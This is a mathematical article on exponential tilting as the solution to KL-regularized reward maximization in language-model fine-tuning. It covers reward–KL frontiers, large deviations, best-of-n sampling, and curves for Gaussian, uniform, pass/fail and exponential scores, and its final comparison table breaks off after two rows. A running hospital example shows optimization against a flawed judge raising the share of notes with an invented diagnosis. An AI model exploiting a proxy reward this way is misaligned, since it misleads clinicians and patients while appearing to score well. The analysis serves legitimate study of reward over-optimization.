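# Exponential tilting models of KL-regularized reward maximization

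## The objective and its exact solution

Exponential tilting changes a probability distribution by multiplying each outcome's probability by the exponential of a constant times the outcome's score, then rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one. This shifts probability toward high-scoring outcomes, and a larger constant shifts it more. Physicists, actuaries and statisticians have long used the operation. It is also the exact solution to a problem that developers pose when they fine-tune a language model, which is to make the outputs score well while keeping the model close to where it started. Anyone who has scored a sample of the original model's outputs can use this solution to estimate how much reward a given amount of optimization will produce. With one further assumption about how the scores are wrong, the same calculation shows when more optimization starts to do harm.

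### Policy, reward and penalty

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft clinical notes from consultation transcripts. Given one transcript (the prompt), the model assigns a probability to every possible note. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by scoring what they do, such a distribution over outputs is called a policy. The model before this training is the reference policy or base policy, π0, and π0(y) is its probability of writing note y.

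The hospital wants notes that a careful physician would approve. The physician's verdict is the gold reward, V. Because physicians' time is expensive, developers optimize a cheaper score, the proxy reward U. It might come from a reward model (a network trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer) or from a second language model acting as judge. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study this arrangement in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, with clinical notes as one test case. They worry that a judge's scores can match the experts' on typical outputs but be too high on a few rare ones, which training then makes common. In experiments, "gold" often means a stand-in for the true reward, such as a larger reward model, because nobody can measure the true reward at scale.

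If developers maximized U and nothing else, the best policy would write the single top-scoring note every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward, and they list translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation among the tasks where researchers have seen reward maximization degrade a model's output. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from π0. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

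KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) ),

which is the average, under the new policy π, of the log ratio between new and old probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π ever produces an output that π0 never would. A policy that always writes one particular note, to which π0 gives probability 0.05, sits log 20 or about 3 nats away.

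The objective is then

J(π) = E_π(U) − β KL(π ‖ π0),

where E_π(U) is the expected proxy reward under π. The positive number β is an exchange rate: how many points of reward a nat of divergence costs. Its inverse, λ = 1/β, measures the strength of optimization. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. They average J over many prompts, but the policy can respond to each prompt independently of the others, so the problem splits into one problem per prompt and a single prompt is enough to study.

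### Why the tilted policy wins

The candidate solution is the tilted policy,

π_λ(y) = π0(y) exp(λU(y)) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) is the mean of exp(λU) under the reference policy. Write K(λ) for log Z(λ). This is the cumulant generating function of the proxy reward, so called because its derivatives at zero are the cumulants (the mean, the variance and so on).

Now take any other policy π with finite KL and finite expected reward. The logarithm of π_λ(y) is log π0(y) + λU(y) − K(λ). Substituting that into the definition of KL gives

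KL(π ‖ π_λ) = KL(π ‖ π0) − λE_π(U) + K(λ).

Multiply by β, use λ = 1/β, and rearrange:

J(π) = βK(1/β) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second subtracts a nonnegative quantity that is zero only when π = π_λ. So the tilted policy is the unique maximizer, and the maximum is βK(1/β). The proof needs no calculus. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this result and several classical ones from a single identity of this kind and the nonnegativity of KL.

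The last equation also implies that any policy π falls short of the maximum by exactly β KL(π ‖ π_λ). The same holds if V replaces U throughout. If a developer aims to maximize the gold objective but perfectly optimizes the proxy instead, the resulting policy falls short of the gold maximum by β times the KL divergence from the proxy's tilted policy to the gold reward's tilted policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues use this shortfall as their measure of regret.

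### A three-response example

Suppose the hospital's model can choose from only three notes. The judge gives higher scores to complete and confident notes, and it does not detect that the third note contains a diagnosis the physician never made. The following calculation uses λ = 1.

| Note | π0 | U | exp(U) | π0 × exp(U) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-line summary | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
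| Complete note | 0.25 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Complete note, invented diagnosis | 0.05 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The products sum to Z(1) = 1.75, and dividing each product by that sum gives the last column. The invented diagnosis now appears in about one note in five, up from one in twenty. Tilting multiplies the odds between any two notes by exp(λ × the difference in their scores), so adding the same constant to all three scores would not change the result.

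The tilted policy has an expected reward of 0.81 and a KL of 0.25 nats, so with β = 1 its objective is 0.56, which equals log 1.75, in agreement with the proof. The reference policy has zero KL and an expected reward of 0.35, so its objective is 0.21 lower than the tilted policy's. This difference equals the KL from the reference policy to the tilted one. Always writing the third note gives the full reward of 2 but a KL of 3.00 nats, so the objective is about −1.

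### When a solution exists, and its limits

The formula requires Z(1/β), the mean of exp(U/β) under the reference policy, to be finite. It always is when there are finitely many outputs or the reward has an upper bound. If the mean is infinite, no best policy exists. Excluding all outputs with reward above some level c and tilting the rest gives a policy whose objective is β times the log of a truncated mean, and this objective grows without limit as c rises. A real language model with a maximum output length has finitely many outputs, so the condition matters when a smooth distribution with a long tail is used to approximate the actual scores.

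As β grows, the penalty on divergence dominates and the tilted policy returns to π0, provided the mean is finite for at least some positive λ. At λ = 0.1 the three notes have probabilities 0.67, 0.27 and 0.06. As β shrinks towards zero, probability concentrates on the highest score, and at λ = 5 the third note has 0.97 of it. If the second and third notes both scored 2, the limit would keep their original ratio of five to one and give them 0.83 and 0.17. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that for pass/fail rewards, such as whether a verifier accepts an answer, the limit is the reference policy conditioned on passing. With β exactly zero, by contrast, every distribution over the passing answers is equally good.

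### A hard cap instead of a penalty

A developer might prefer to maximize expected reward subject to a KL of at most ε nats. The solution is again a tilted policy, with λ chosen so that its KL is exactly ε. This policy is the unique maximizer of J, so any other policy with at least as much expected reward must have a KL above ε. *GAV* (2026) contains a similar proof, stated for losses. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by convex optimization, where λ comes from the multiplier on the constraint.

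In the example, a KL cap of 0.25 nats selects λ = 1. A cap above 3 nats would never bind, because even always writing the third note gives a KL divergence below 3 nats. In practice, the penalty and the cap differ when the reward changes scale. Doubling every score doubles the effective strength of optimization under a fixed β but doesn't change the capped solution. A separate cap for each prompt also generally means a different λ for each prompt, whereas the usual penalty applies one λ to all of them.

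### Where the formula comes from

In statistical physics, the formula is called the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. A system in contact with a heat bath occupies each state with probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), so −U corresponds to energy and β to temperature. Fredrik Esscher introduced the same reweighting to insurance risk theory in 1932, and actuaries still call it the Esscher transform.

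Control theorists arrived at the same mathematics by asking how hard to steer a system that also moves at random. *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (Kappen, 2005) showed that, for one class of these problems, the lowest achievable expected cost is a free energy, the logarithm of an average of exponentiated costs, with noise in the role of temperature. Soon afterwards, *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov) let the controller rescale the system's transition probabilities freely and defined the control cost as the KL divergence from the uncontrolled probabilities. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives a minimal example, in which a fair coin can be biased before it is tossed, and heads costs 1 while tails costs nothing. The optimal probability of heads is 0.27, which is the tilt of a fair coin at λ = 1. *Optimal control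 as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) applied the KL cost to whole trajectories and found an optimal cost of −log Z, the counterpart of βK(1/β) above.

According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered these results. Rafailov and colleagues then solved the formula for the reward, which gives U(y) = β log(π_λ(y)/π0(y)) + βK(1/β). The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses. This let them train a model directly on people's pairwise preferences, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

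### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(λU) as the evidence, and the tilted policy as the posterior. A large β then means weak evidence and, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) puts it, a modest update. Tilting by λ₁ and then by λ₂ is the same as tilting once by λ₁ + λ₂, just as two independent pieces of evidence combine.

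Rejection sampling draws exactly from the tilted policy without any training. We draw a note from the reference policy and accept it with probability exp(λ(U − 2)), where U is the note's score and 2 is the top score. At λ = 1, the three notes have acceptance probabilities of 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and we accept about 24% of all draws.

The Bayesian reading treats the reward as evidence but does not determine how much weight that evidence should get. Reward models are commonly based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two responses' scores is the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. On that scale, tilting at λ = 1 multiplies the reference odds between two responses by the raters' odds of preferring one to the other. Any other λ gives the raters' opinion more or less weight, and Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading offers limited guidance on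 such settings. This reading also justifies the penalty only for someone who wants the reference policy's variety for its own sake. Someone who only wants the best response would see the penalty as protection against a faulty proxy.

The more useful part of the argument separates two ways to fail. The target distribution may be wrong because U does not accurately measure what people want, or training may not reach the target even when it is right.

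### What the model idealizes

The proof lets π be any distribution, but a neural network can represent only some distributions. An agent acting in a random environment is restricted further, because tilting the distribution over whole trajectories would also change the probabilities of events the agent does not control. The equation for J still holds under these restrictions. As Dymetman notes, maximizing J over a limited class of policies means finding the member with the smallest KL to the tilted policy, but that member may look very different from the target. His toy example has five outputs, three of them valid. One policy is valid 93% of the time and otherwise close to the reference policy conditioned on validity. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. When β is below about 0.06, the second policy has the higher objective. He picked these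 policies by hand, so the example shows how the objective ranks them but not which policy training would produce.

The model also assumes that optimization runs to completion. Real runs take a finite number of noisy steps and end when someone chooses to stop them, which is why Dandapanthula and colleagues call the tilt a "simplifying assumption" about post-training. How far trained policies are from the tilted one is an empirical question.

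Finally, U stays the same throughout. Many developers instead collect new human comparisons of the current model's outputs and retrain the reward model between rounds. If each round started from the previous round's policy and ran to completion, the result would still be a tilt of π0, but by the sum of the successive rewards, each multiplied by its own λ. The distribution of any single reward model's score under π0 would then not be enough to predict the result.

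## Expected reward and KL from the cumulant generating function

With a single fixed reward, the distribution of scores under π0 is enough to predict both the expected reward and the KL divergence of the tilted policy. This is because tilting multiplies the probabilities of two notes with the same score by the same factor, regardless of their wording. The cumulant generating function K(λ) summarizes the score distribution in one curve. If K is finite on both sides of λ, as it always is for bounded scores, its value and first two derivatives at λ give the expected reward, the KL divergence and the rates at which both change.

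### Reward, variance and KL

Differentiating K(λ) = log Σ π0(y) exp(λU(y)) gives

K′(λ) = Σ π0(y) U(y) exp(λU(y)) / Z(λ) = Σ π_λ(y) U(y),

which is the expected reward of the tilted policy. Differentiating again, with the quotient rule, gives the mean of U² minus the square of the mean of U, both under π_λ. So K″(λ) is the variance of the reward under the tilted policy. A variance is never negative, so stronger optimization never lowers the expected proxy reward, and it strictly raises it unless every output has the same score.

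For the KL, start from the log ratio of the two policies, log(π_λ(y)/π0(y)) = λU(y) − K(λ). Its average under π_λ is

KL(π_λ ‖ π0) = λK′(λ) − K(λ).

When we differentiate this, the two K′(λ) terms cancel and leave λK″(λ).

A small increase in λ therefore raises reward at the rate K″(λ) and KL at the rate λK″(λ). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 1/λ, or β, which is the slope of the reward-KL frontier, the curve of the highest expected reward attainable at each KL. The slope falls as λ grows, so the frontier is concave. This fits the earlier description of β as an exchange rate, since the optimizer increases KL until one more nat would add only β points of reward.

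For the three notes, with reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and scores 0, 1 and 2, the formulas give:

| λ | K(λ) | Expected reward | Variance | KL (nats) | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 1.38 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 7.04 | 1.97 | 0.03 | 2.79 | 0.2 |

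The first quarter of a nat of KL raises expected reward by 0.46 points. Increasing KL from 1.11 to 2.79 nats adds only 0.58. The frontier ends at an expected reward of 2 and a KL of 3.00 nats, where all the probability is on the third note.

The variance first rises, because tilting moves probability from the common low-scoring note to the rarer ones, and then falls as probability concentrates on the third note. As a result, reward accelerates with λ until λ is about 1.3 and then levels off. Plotted against KL, reward shows diminishing returns throughout, so an accelerating curve in a sweep over λ is not evidence that the frontier bends upward.

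*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows that the gain equals β times the sum of the KL from the tilted policy to the reference policy and the KL in the opposite direction. The second KL is K(λ) − λK′(0), so the sum is λ(K′(λ) − K′(0)), which is λ times the gain. In the example at λ = 1, the two KLs are 0.25 and 0.21, and the gain is 0.46. The paper presents this identity as an improvement on square-root approximations, and it does hold for any score distribution. But it is equivalent to the expression in terms of K′(λ), and on its own it doesn't give the gain as a function of KL. It does imply that the gain is always at least β times the KL from the tilted policy to the reference policy, because the second KL cannot be negative.

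### The least KL for a given reward

A developer may want to start from the other end and ask how much KL a target reward r requires. The proof that the tilted policy is optimal used the equation

KL(π ‖ π_λ) = KL(π ‖ π0) − λE_π(U) + K(λ).

The left side is never negative, so any policy with expected reward r must have a KL of at least λr − K(λ). This holds for every λ, and the best choice of λ gives the strongest bound:

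K*(r) = the largest value over λ of λr − K(λ).

This is the Legendre transform of K, written K*(r). Setting the derivative r − K′(λ) to zero gives the λ at which the tilted policy's expected reward is r. At that λ, the bound equals λK′(λ) − K(λ), which is the tilted policy's KL. The tilted policy therefore attains the bound, and K*(r) is the least KL needed to reach r. For rewards above the reference mean, the frontier is the graph of K* with its axes swapped. Dymetman derives this duality and other classical results from a single KL identity.

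On a plot of K against λ, the transform is the greatest height of a straight line from the origin above the curve. The curve starts at the origin with slope 0.35, the reference policy's mean reward, and bends upward. For a line of slope 0.81, the vertical gap widens until λ = 1, where the curve has become as steep as the line, and then shrinks. At λ = 1 the line is at 0.81 and the curve at 0.56, so the gap is 0.25, the KL in the table. For a line of slope 2, the gap keeps widening toward 3.00, the KL of always writing the third note. For any steeper line it widens without limit, consistent with the fact that no policy can average more than the top score.

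A cruder way to raise the score is to discard every two-line summary and keep the other notes in their original proportions. This gives an expected reward of 1.17. The resulting policy keeps 30% of the reference policy's outputs, so its KL is −log 0.30, or 1.20 nats. A tilted policy reaches the same reward at 0.71 nats and a reward of 1.43 at 1.20 nats.

### How close a near-optimal policy must be

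The filtered policy is well below the frontier. A policy that nearly reaches the frontier must also resemble the tilted policy, according to a lemma that Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove. Let π_λ be the tilted policy with a KL of exactly Δ. Let ψ be another policy with a KL of at most Δ and an expected reward no more than ε below that of π_λ. Then

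KL(ψ ‖ π_λ) ≤ λε.

The proof applies the equation above to ψ and to π_λ and subtracts, which gives

KL(ψ ‖ π_λ) = KL(ψ ‖ π0) − KL(π_λ ‖ π0) + λ(E_λ(U) − E_ψ(U)),

where E_λ and E_ψ are expectations under the two policies. The first difference on the right is at most zero and the last term is at most λε. If ψ uses the whole budget, the bound is an equality. The filtered policy has a shortfall of 0.27 at λ = 2.1, and it lies 0.56 nats from the tilted policy.

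The guarantee weakens as optimization gets stronger, because λ multiplies the shortfall. At β = 0.01, a shortfall of 0.02 points, which would be invisible on most plots, allows a divergence of 2 nats. A policy that drops 86% of the tilted policy's probability mass and rescales the rest has this divergence. At small β, a point that seems to touch the frontier is therefore weak evidence that the model has kept its variety.

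### Cramér's theorem

The function K* appeared in the 1930s in the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér's work on how often the average of many independent draws lands far from its expected value. In the hospital example, this means studying how likely it is that n notes written independently by the reference model have an average score of at least r, for some r above the mean.

For any positive λ, if the average is at least r, then exp(λ × total score) is at least exp(λnr). The probability that the average is at least r therefore cannot exceed the mean of exp(λ × total score) divided by exp(λnr). Because the notes are independent, that mean is exp(nK(λ)), so the bound is exp(−n(λr − K(λ))). Choosing λ to minimize the bound gives exp(−nK*(r)). By Cramér's theorem, this is the correct exponential rate, meaning that −log of the probability, divided by n, converges to K*(r) as n grows.

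For 100 notes and an average of at least 0.81, the bound is about e⁻²⁵, or one in 80 billion. The actual probability is smaller by a factor of about twelve, which barely affects the rate when n is large.

The two problems share a function because the mix of notes that reaches a high average with the least KL is also the most probable mix in a reference batch with that average. If a batch of 100 reference notes happens to average 0.81, it will typically contain about 40 summaries, 39 complete notes and 21 notes with an invented diagnosis, which are the tilted policy's proportions at λ = 1. K* measures how improbable those proportions are, per note, when the notes come from the reference policy.

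The theorem is about averages, so K*(r) differs from the negative log probability that a single note scores r or more. A note scores at least 1 with probability 0.30, which gives a negative log probability of 1.20 nats, whereas K*(1) is 0.47 nats. K*(1) is smaller because an average of 1 allows some notes to score 0 if others score 2.

### The first nats of optimization

Near the reference policy, the whole histogram matters less than its first few cumulants. Let μ, σ² and κ₃ be the mean, variance and third cumulant of the scores under π0. Then

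K(λ) = μλ + σ²λ²/2 + κ₃λ³/6 + …

and the identities for reward and KL give

gain = σ²λ + κ₃λ²/2 + …

KL = σ²λ²/2 + κ₃λ³/3 + …

To leading order λ is √(2KL)/σ, so the gain is σ√(2KL). For the next term, solve the second series for λ to one more order, which gives λ ≈ √(2KL)/σ − 2κ₃KL/(3σ⁴). Substituting this into the gain produces two terms proportional to KL, −2κ₃KL/(3σ²) and +κ₃KL/σ², which leave κ₃KL/(3σ²). Writing the skewness as κ₃/σ³, we get

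gain ≈ σ [ √(2KL) + skewness × KL/3 ].

In *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, Lam (2013) proved this expansion to find how wrong a simulation's output, such as the waiting time of a queue's hundredth customer, could be if its input distribution were off by a small KL. The worst case is again an exponential tilt. The proof requires only that the scores are not all equal and that K is finite in some interval around zero. The expansion's error is of order KL to the power 3/2.

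The three notes have σ = 0.57 and a skewness of 1.40, and the approximations compare with the exact gain as follows:

| KL (nats) | Exact gain | Square root only | With skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.199 |
| 0.25 | 0.461 | 0.406 | 0.474 |
| 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| 2.79 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 2.10 |

With the correction, the error is below 3% at a quarter of a nat. The corrected formula is useless in the last row, where adding the predicted gain of 2.10 to the starting reward of 0.35 gives more than the top score. The next-order term is σ(2KL)^(3/2) × (excess kurtosis/24 − skewness²/18), and including it brings the estimate at a quarter of a nat to 0.460.

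When rewards under the reference policy are positively skewed, a few outputs score far above the mean. The variance grows as tilting shifts probability toward them, so expected reward rises more per nat of KL than the square-root law predicts. When scores bunch up near a ceiling, the skewness is negative and expected reward rises less than the law predicts.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found the square-root pattern in practice, with reward-model scores rising roughly in proportion to √KL during reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation does not mention tilting. KL has its minimum at the starting policy, so a small change in the policy raises it quadratically. The starting policy had not yet been optimized for the reward, so the same change moves the reward linearly.

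That argument covers almost any smooth path away from π0. Suppose training changes each output's probability from π0(y) to π0(y)(1 + t g(y)), where t is small and g averages zero under π0. The gain is t times the covariance of U and g, and the KL is about t² times half the variance of g. Eliminating t gives

gain ≈ ρσ√(2KL),

where ρ is the correlation between U and g under the reference policy. Tilting moves in the direction g = U − μ, for which ρ = 1. Any other direction with a positive correlation also gives a square-root curve, only a lower one. So a straight line on a plot of reward against √KL does not show that a trained policy is close to the tilted one. Its slope is more informative, because near the origin the slope divided by σ√2 estimates ρ.

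The same paper suggests that the linear relation might be an upper bound on reward at each KL. The table shows that a line of slope σ√2 is not an upper bound, because the exact gain exceeds it when the scores are positively skewed. A linear upper bound exists only if the scores' tails are thin enough, and it may require replacing σ with a larger constant.

### Long outputs

A language model writes an output one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Yang and colleagues ask how reward and KL grow with the number of tokens, m. They make the strong assumptions that the reference model is memoryless (it draws every token independently from the same distribution) and that the reward is the sum of a fixed score for each token.

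Under these assumptions, exp(λU) is a product of one factor per token, so the tilted policy is also memoryless. It tilts each token's distribution by the same λ. If K₁ is the cumulant generating function for one token's score, then K(λ) = mK₁(λ), where m is the length. At a fixed λ, expected reward and KL are therefore both proportional to m.

Under the additive model, the standard deviation of the total score grows as √m with the number of tokens m, while its skewness shrinks as 1/√m, so the size of the skewness correction relative to the leading term depends on the KL per token. For a 500-token output whose per-token scores have a skewness of 1.4, the correction is only about 5% of the leading term at a total KL of 10 nats, or 0.02 nats per token. A square-root curve can therefore persist for many nats. This may not hold for actual reward models, because one invented diagnosis can change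 the score of an entire clinical note.

The central result is a large-deviation principle, a statement of how fast the probability of an unusual outcome shrinks as m grows. Under the tilted policy, reward per token settles at K₁′(λ). The probability that it is instead close to some other value t decays like exp(−m × rate), with

rate = K₁*(t) − λt + K₁(λ).

This rate is the single-token KL divergence from the tilt whose mean score is t to the tilt at λ. When λ = 0, it is K₁*(t), and the statement becomes Cramér's theorem with tokens in place of notes. So in a long output from this model, the expected reward is also the typical one. This isn't true in the three-note example, where no note scores the expected 0.81.

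Yang and colleagues then apply their closeness lemma to best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL from the reference policy is at most log n, so if n = exp(mδ), this bound equals the total KL of a tilted policy at δ nats per token. They show that the two methods' rewards per token converge as m grows. The lemma then implies that the KL from the best-of-n policy to the tilted policy, divided by m, goes to zero.

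Because the divergence is divided by m, the total divergence could still grow, only more slowly than the length. The required n is also very large for realistic outputs. An output of 200 tokens at 0.1 nats each would need e²⁰, or about 485 million, draws. A numerical check in the same paper, using randomly generated reference distributions and rewards, is more relevant to practice. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the total divergence stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it could be much larger, though still below 0.5 nats.

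*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) relaxes the first assumption. It lets each token depend on a fixed window of earlier ones and lets the reward be a sum of scores for successive windows, as with repetition penalties. The tilted policy still depends only on the window, but its probabilities now vary with position, because a choice early in the output affects which rewards are reachable later. Far from the end of a long output, these probabilities settle to constant values. The paper proves a large-deviation principle for the average reward in this setting too, and best-of-n again approaches the tilted policy per token.

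For the two methods to agree exactly on a single draw with continuous scores, the scores must follow a reversed exponential distribution, which has a hard ceiling and a tail that decays exponentially below it.

### Many prompts

The discussion so far covers a single prompt, but a deployed model answers many. Each prompt x has its own score distribution and therefore its own function K_x, while the usual penalty applies the same λ to all prompts. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the resulting optimal value as the average of each prompt's β log Z.

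Researchers normally plot average reward against average KL, as Yang and colleagues describe. Let K̄(λ) be the average of K_x(λ) over prompts. Differentiation and averaging commute, so the average reward is K̄′(λ), the average KL is λK̄′(λ) − K̄(λ), and the slope of the averaged curve is still β. The small-KL expansion also holds for these averages, with the average within-prompt variance and third cumulant replacing σ² and κ₃.

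This curve is the frontier for a budget on average KL, as defined in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). With a shared λ, a small increase in KL would add the same expected reward on every prompt, so shifting KL from one prompt to another cannot raise the average reward. KL still differs widely across prompts. For small λ, a prompt's KL is about λ²/2 times the variance of its scores, so prompts with varied scores use most of the budget. Success rates can also differ under a shared λ. In the pass/fail case that Dymetman works out, the λ that raises a 50% success rate to 90% raises a 10% rate only to 50%.

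A tempting shortcut is to put all the scores for all prompts into one histogram and compute a single K from it. This gives the wrong curve. Suppose two prompts are equally common and each has two equally likely responses. For a routine follow-up visit the responses score −0.5 and 0.5, and for a complicated hospital admission they score −2 and 2. At λ = 1:

| | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
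| Follow-up visit | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Hospital admission | 1.93 | 0.60 |
| Correct average | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| Pooled scores | 1.54 | 0.64 |

No policy can achieve the pooled reward, because always choosing the better response gives 0.5 on one prompt and 2 on the other, for an average of 1.25. The pooled calculation exceeds this because it tilts the mix of prompts as well as the responses, so the admission makes up 77% of cases instead of half. A policy can't change the mix of prompts it receives. Because pooling allows that extra change, the pooled curve is never below the true frontier. At the correct average KL of 0.36 nats, it gives a reward of 1.19 instead of 1.08.

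The two prompts have the same mean score, so the pooled variance equals the average within-prompt variance and the curves agree at very small KL. When the means differ, the curves disagree even at very small KL. For example, suppose every response to one prompt scores 0 and every response to the other scores 1. No policy can improve the expected reward, but the pooled scores are half 0s and half 1s, so the pooled curve rises with KL. Subtracting each prompt's mean score before pooling removes this error but not the one in the table, where the means were already equal. Computing K separately for each prompt and averaging the results is reliable.

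## Proxy reward curves for particular score distributions

For a single prompt, K sometimes has a simple formula, which determines the whole reward-KL frontier. Normal, uniform, pass/fail and exponential scores give very different frontiers, mainly because the distributions differ in how high their rare top scores are.

Under tilting, a normal distribution stays normal, an exponential one stays exponential, and pass/fail scores stay pass/fail with a higher success rate. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) explains that they do so because all three are exponential families, with densities of the form h(u) exp(ηT(u)). Tilting by a reward proportional to T(u) therefore only adds a constant to the parameter η. Within each of these families (with fixed variance in the normal case), the KL divergence between two members depends only on their means. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic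 Bandits and Beyond* (2011) uses this fact to choose among gambles with unknown average payoffs. Here the two means are the expected rewards before and after optimization, so a single equation describes the frontier.

### Gaussian scores

Suppose the scores under π0 are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The tilted density is proportional to exp(λu − (u − μ)²/(2σ²)), and completing the square turns the exponent into

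−(u − μ − λσ²)²/(2σ²) + μλ + σ²λ²/2.

The first term describes a normal distribution with mean μ + λσ² and the original variance. The other two do not depend on u, and they make up K(λ). Tilting therefore slides the bell curve to the right by λσ² without changing its width. The KL is λ²σ²/2, and eliminating λ gives

gain = σ√(2KL).

For most score distributions, this square-root law holds only near the reference policy. For Gaussian scores it is exact at every KL, because all cumulants after the variance are zero. A KL of 2 nats gives a gain of 2σ, at λ = 2/σ, and a gain of 4σ requires 8 nats. Increasing the gain from kσ to (k + 1)σ requires another k + ½ nats.

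The formula has no upper limit, so at high KL divergence it depends on outputs too rare to appear in samples. At 8 nats, the average output scores as high as the best of about 32,000 reference outputs. At 50 nats, the average is 10σ above the reference mean, which a reference output would exceed about once in 10²³ draws. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, treat normal scores as a reasonable example of what reward models produce. They calculate that with σ = 1 and β = 0.1, estimating the normalizing constant Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples, since almost all of Z comes from outputs about ten standard deviations above the mean.

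### Uniform scores

A uniform distribution on [0, 1] does have a ceiling, and outputs just below it are as common as any others. Its cumulant generating function is

K(λ) = log((e^λ − 1)/λ),

and differentiating gives

expected reward = 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ.

Tilting turns the uniform score distribution into one whose density rises exponentially over the interval from 0 to 1 and is zero elsewhere. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) derives these formulas and the KL, which is λ times the expected reward minus K(λ), as before. At λ = 10, the expected reward is 0.90 and the KL is 1.30 nats.

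When λ is large, e^(−λ) is negligible. The expected reward is then close to 1 − 1/λ and the KL is close to log λ − 1, so

1 − expected reward ≈ e^(−KL − 1).

Each additional nat of KL divides the gap between the reward and its maximum of 1 by about 2.7. Raising the reward from 0.90 to 0.95 takes about 0.69 nats, and so does raising it from 0.95 to 0.975. A reward of exactly 1 would require infinite KL, because a continuous distribution gives the top score zero probability.

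### Pass/fail scores

Now suppose a verifier checks each note against the transcript and returns 1 or 0, and the reference policy passes with probability p. Then K(λ) = log(1 − p + pe^λ), and the success rate under the tilted policy is

r = pe^λ/(1 − p + pe^λ).

This is a logistic curve in λ, because tilting adds λ to the log odds of success. With p = 0.01, the success rate is 2.7% at λ = 1, 50% at λ = 4.6, and 90% at λ = 6.8. In a sweep over β, nearly all the improvement would therefore appear within a narrow range, and a developer who stopped at β = 1 might conclude that the reward was not working.

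The KL is the divergence between two coin flips with success rates r and p:

KL = r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.01, reaching 50% success requires a KL of 1.61 nats, and reaching 90% requires 3.82. The KL cannot exceed log(1/p), here 4.61 nats, which is the value for discarding every failure and keeping the successes in their original proportions. The 3.00-nat limit in the three-note example arises the same way. For a task that the reference policy solves once in a million attempts, the limit is 13.8 nats.

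Dymetman proposes choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. A target of 90% requires β = 0.23 when the base rate is 10% and β = 0.45 when it is 50%. When the base rate is 90%, β is infinite. The same β therefore produces different success rates from different base models, which makes comparisons at a fixed β hard to interpret. The method requires an estimate of the base rate p, which can be computed from a batch of scored reference outputs. Applying the method separately to each prompt would lose the efficiency of a shared λ.

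### Exponential scores

If the scores are exponential with mean θ, an output that scores θ points higher is e times rarer, however high the score already is. The mean of exp(λU) is 1/(1 − θλ) when λ is below 1/θ and infinite otherwise. A best policy therefore exists only for β above θ. In that range,

K(λ) = −log(1 − θλ)

expected reward = θ/(1 − θλ).

The tilted scores are again exponential, with a larger mean and so a larger spread. Writing x for the expected reward divided by θ, the KL is

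KL = x − 1 − log x.

At β = 1.25θ, for example, the expected reward is 5θ and the KL is 2.39 nats. For large x the logarithm is small next to x, so reward becomes nearly linear in KL. The slope of the frontier equals β, which stays above θ, so every additional nat adds more than θ points of reward. Going from 5θ to 10θ takes another 4.31 nats, or about 1.16θ per nat.

Plotted against β, the same curve grows without bound as β falls toward θ. Expected reward is θβ/(β − θ), which equals 2θ at β = 2θ, 11θ at β = 1.1θ and 101θ at β = 1.01θ. A real model's reward would level off at the highest score it can produce, but a small decrease in β could still shift the policy from a modest improvement to its most extreme outputs.

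### The four curves compared

| Scores under π0 | K(λ) | Expected reward r | KL needed for reward r | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | μλ + σ²λ²/2 | μ + σ²λ | (r − μ)²/(2σ²) | gain of 2σ at 2 nats |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | log((e^λ − 1)/λ) | 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ | about log(1/(1 − r)) − 1 near the top | reward 0.90 at 1.30 nats |
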